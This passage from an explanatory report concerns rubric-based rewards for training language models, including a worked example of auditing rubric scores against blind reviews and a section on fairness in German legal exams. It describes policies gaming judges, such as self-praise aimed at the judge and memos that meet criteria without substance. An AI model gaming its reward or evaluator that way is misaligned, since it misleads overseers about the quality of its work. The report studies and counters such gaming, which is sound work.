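Rubric writers can also add absence criteria, which carried little weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined. Errors are harder to list in advance than requirements, because an answer can contain any number of false or irrelevant statements. The likely errors also change as the policy learns. For example, a policy may start telling the judge how relevant its advice is, and few people would think to penalize self-praise before seeing this happen.

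A general criterion such as "makes no false claim" covers every factual error, but the verifier has to find them. A specific one, such as "does not recommend aspirin for this child," is easier to check but catches only one mistake. Weak answers help rubric writers because the errors in them can be turned into specific criteria, and RubricArmor produces flawed answers on purpose. In *Chasing the Tail*, comparing good answers led to penalties and prohibitions more often than comparing excellent ones, presumably because the excellent ones contained fewer obvious mistakes.

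For PubMedQA, Fan and Yoon used a template with three positive and three negative criteria. The negative ones penalize unsupported claims, contradictions or exaggerations of the abstract, and missing or generic reasoning. These criteria are general enough to apply to every question, and the verifier can check answers against a short source text.

There is little direct evidence about how much weight absence criteria should have. Gunjal and colleagues found no benefit from them, and none of the methods above isolates the effect of adding them.

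### Comparing rubric scores with blind reviews

None of these remedies shows whether a rubric is still working. To find out, an organization can score everything with the rubric and send a random sample to reviewers who see neither the rubric nor its scores. The results of Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that reviewers who use the same rubric may miss a decline.

Suppose a company scores 1,000 memos a month with a rubric, and blind reviewers rate a random 50 of them from 0 to 100. At 30 minutes per memo, the reviews take 25 hours a month. The company first sets a baseline with 200 memos. The rubric averages below cover only the memos the reviewers rated.

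| Period | Rubric average | Blind average | Gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 64 | 6 | |
| Month 1 | 74 | 67 | 7 | +1 |
| Month 2 | 78 | 67 | 11 | +5 |
| Month 3 | 82 | 62 | 20 | +14 |

The baseline gap of 6 points may only mean that the reviewers are harsher than the rubric, so the concern is whether the gap grows. If the difference between a memo's two scores has a standard deviation of 14 points, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points for a sample of 50 and 1 point for the baseline. The standard error of the change is then √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 points.

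A reasonable rule is to draw another 50 memos immediately if the gap has grown by more than 4.5 points, about two standard errors. Two false warnings in a row would be rare, so if the second sample also exceeds the limit, the company stops using the rubric for decisions. It then examines the memos with the highest rubric scores and lowest blind ratings, and revises the criteria they met without substance. In this example, the first warning comes in month 2, before the blind average starts to fall.

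A developer can use the same rule to pause training and return to the version with the highest blind score. The two-judge check in the dropout experiments worked on a similar principle. A constant bias in either judge can't make one score rise while the other falls, but a bias that changes as the policy changes can. The stronger judge in those experiments used a different rubric from the one in training, so it could have missed faults that neither rubric covered.

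Blind reviewers can be superficial too, and their ratings might rise each month just because the memos are getting longer. They need enough time to check claims, and they should sometimes compare a new memo with an older one of similar length. The blind ratings should also stay out of the training reward, since the policy could otherwise learn to write memos that only look good to the reviewers.

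### Fair notice and reasons

Hidden or changing criteria may be unfair to human authors, who can't prepare for a requirement they don't know about. This matters especially in legal examinations, which can decide whether someone enters a profession. Nagl explains that German examination law requires each examiner to apply the same standards to every answer to a task. Candidates are entitled to the essential reasons for their grade, and an examiner must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong.

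Drawing different criteria for each candidate would conflict with equal standards, because two identical answers could get different grades. Changing the rubric halfway through a pile of exams has the same problem. Nagl recommends fixing the rubric before grading begins. An examiner who finds a defect later should document the change and regrade every answer the old version affected.

One reply is that the reviewer can publish all 20 items, draw five after the deadline, use the same five for everyone, and then give each author the verdicts and reasons. Ordinary exams work much like this, since students know the syllabus but not the questions. Authors know in advance everything that might count, and they can challenge any verdict.

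This doesn't remove luck. An author who prepared eight items can outscore one who prepared ten if the draw includes more of the first author's items. For a decision with serious consequences, the reviewer could check all 20 items when a score is close to the pass mark.

The reply also doesn't justify grading people on criteria that reviewers invent after reading their work. Reviewers can instead add such criteria to the public standard for the next round. Keeping the standard itself secret would have another drawback, because students learn from rubrics. Nagl cites evidence that using rubrics for practice and feedback improves performance, but warns that students may learn the rubric instead of the law.

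### Costs and evidence

| Remedy | What it changes | Extra cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset of criteria | What the author can predict | Almost none | Clear gain in science, uncertain gain in medicine; an LLM judged both |
| New criteria during training | Chance that appearance passes | Repeated comparisons for every question | Gains of up to 8%, partly from LLM judges |
| MetaRubric | Chance that appearance passes | Extra scoring, paired questions and repeated revision | Large gains over standard training, small ones over better algorithms |
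| Criteria from excellent answers | Chance that appearance passes, and its cost | Strong answers and several revisions before training | Gains on expert-written tests; decline delayed |
| Attack and repair | Chance that appearance passes | Up to seven rounds per rubric before training | Better at ranking existing answers; only short training runs |
| Absence criteria | Chance that padding and errors pass | Collecting errors and checking for them | Little direct evidence |
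| Blind sample | Detects failure | Reviewers' time, or a stronger model | Repeated checks exposed the decline in dropout runs, but with an LLM judge |

A developer can try dropout first, because it takes one small change to the reward calculation and no extra calls to the judge. Attacking a rubric beforehand is also worthwhile if the rubric will guide many decisions, since the work is done only once. MetaRubric is harder to justify on the current evidence, because switching to a better training algorithm produced most of the same gain on PubMedQA.

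The blind sample is worth doing alongside any of the other measures, because policies still declined with dropout and with the best rubrics from *Chasing the Tail*. If 25 hours a month is too much, the company could halve the sample to 25 memos, but that would raise the standard error of the change to about 3 points, so it would have to wait for the gap to grow by 6 points before acting.
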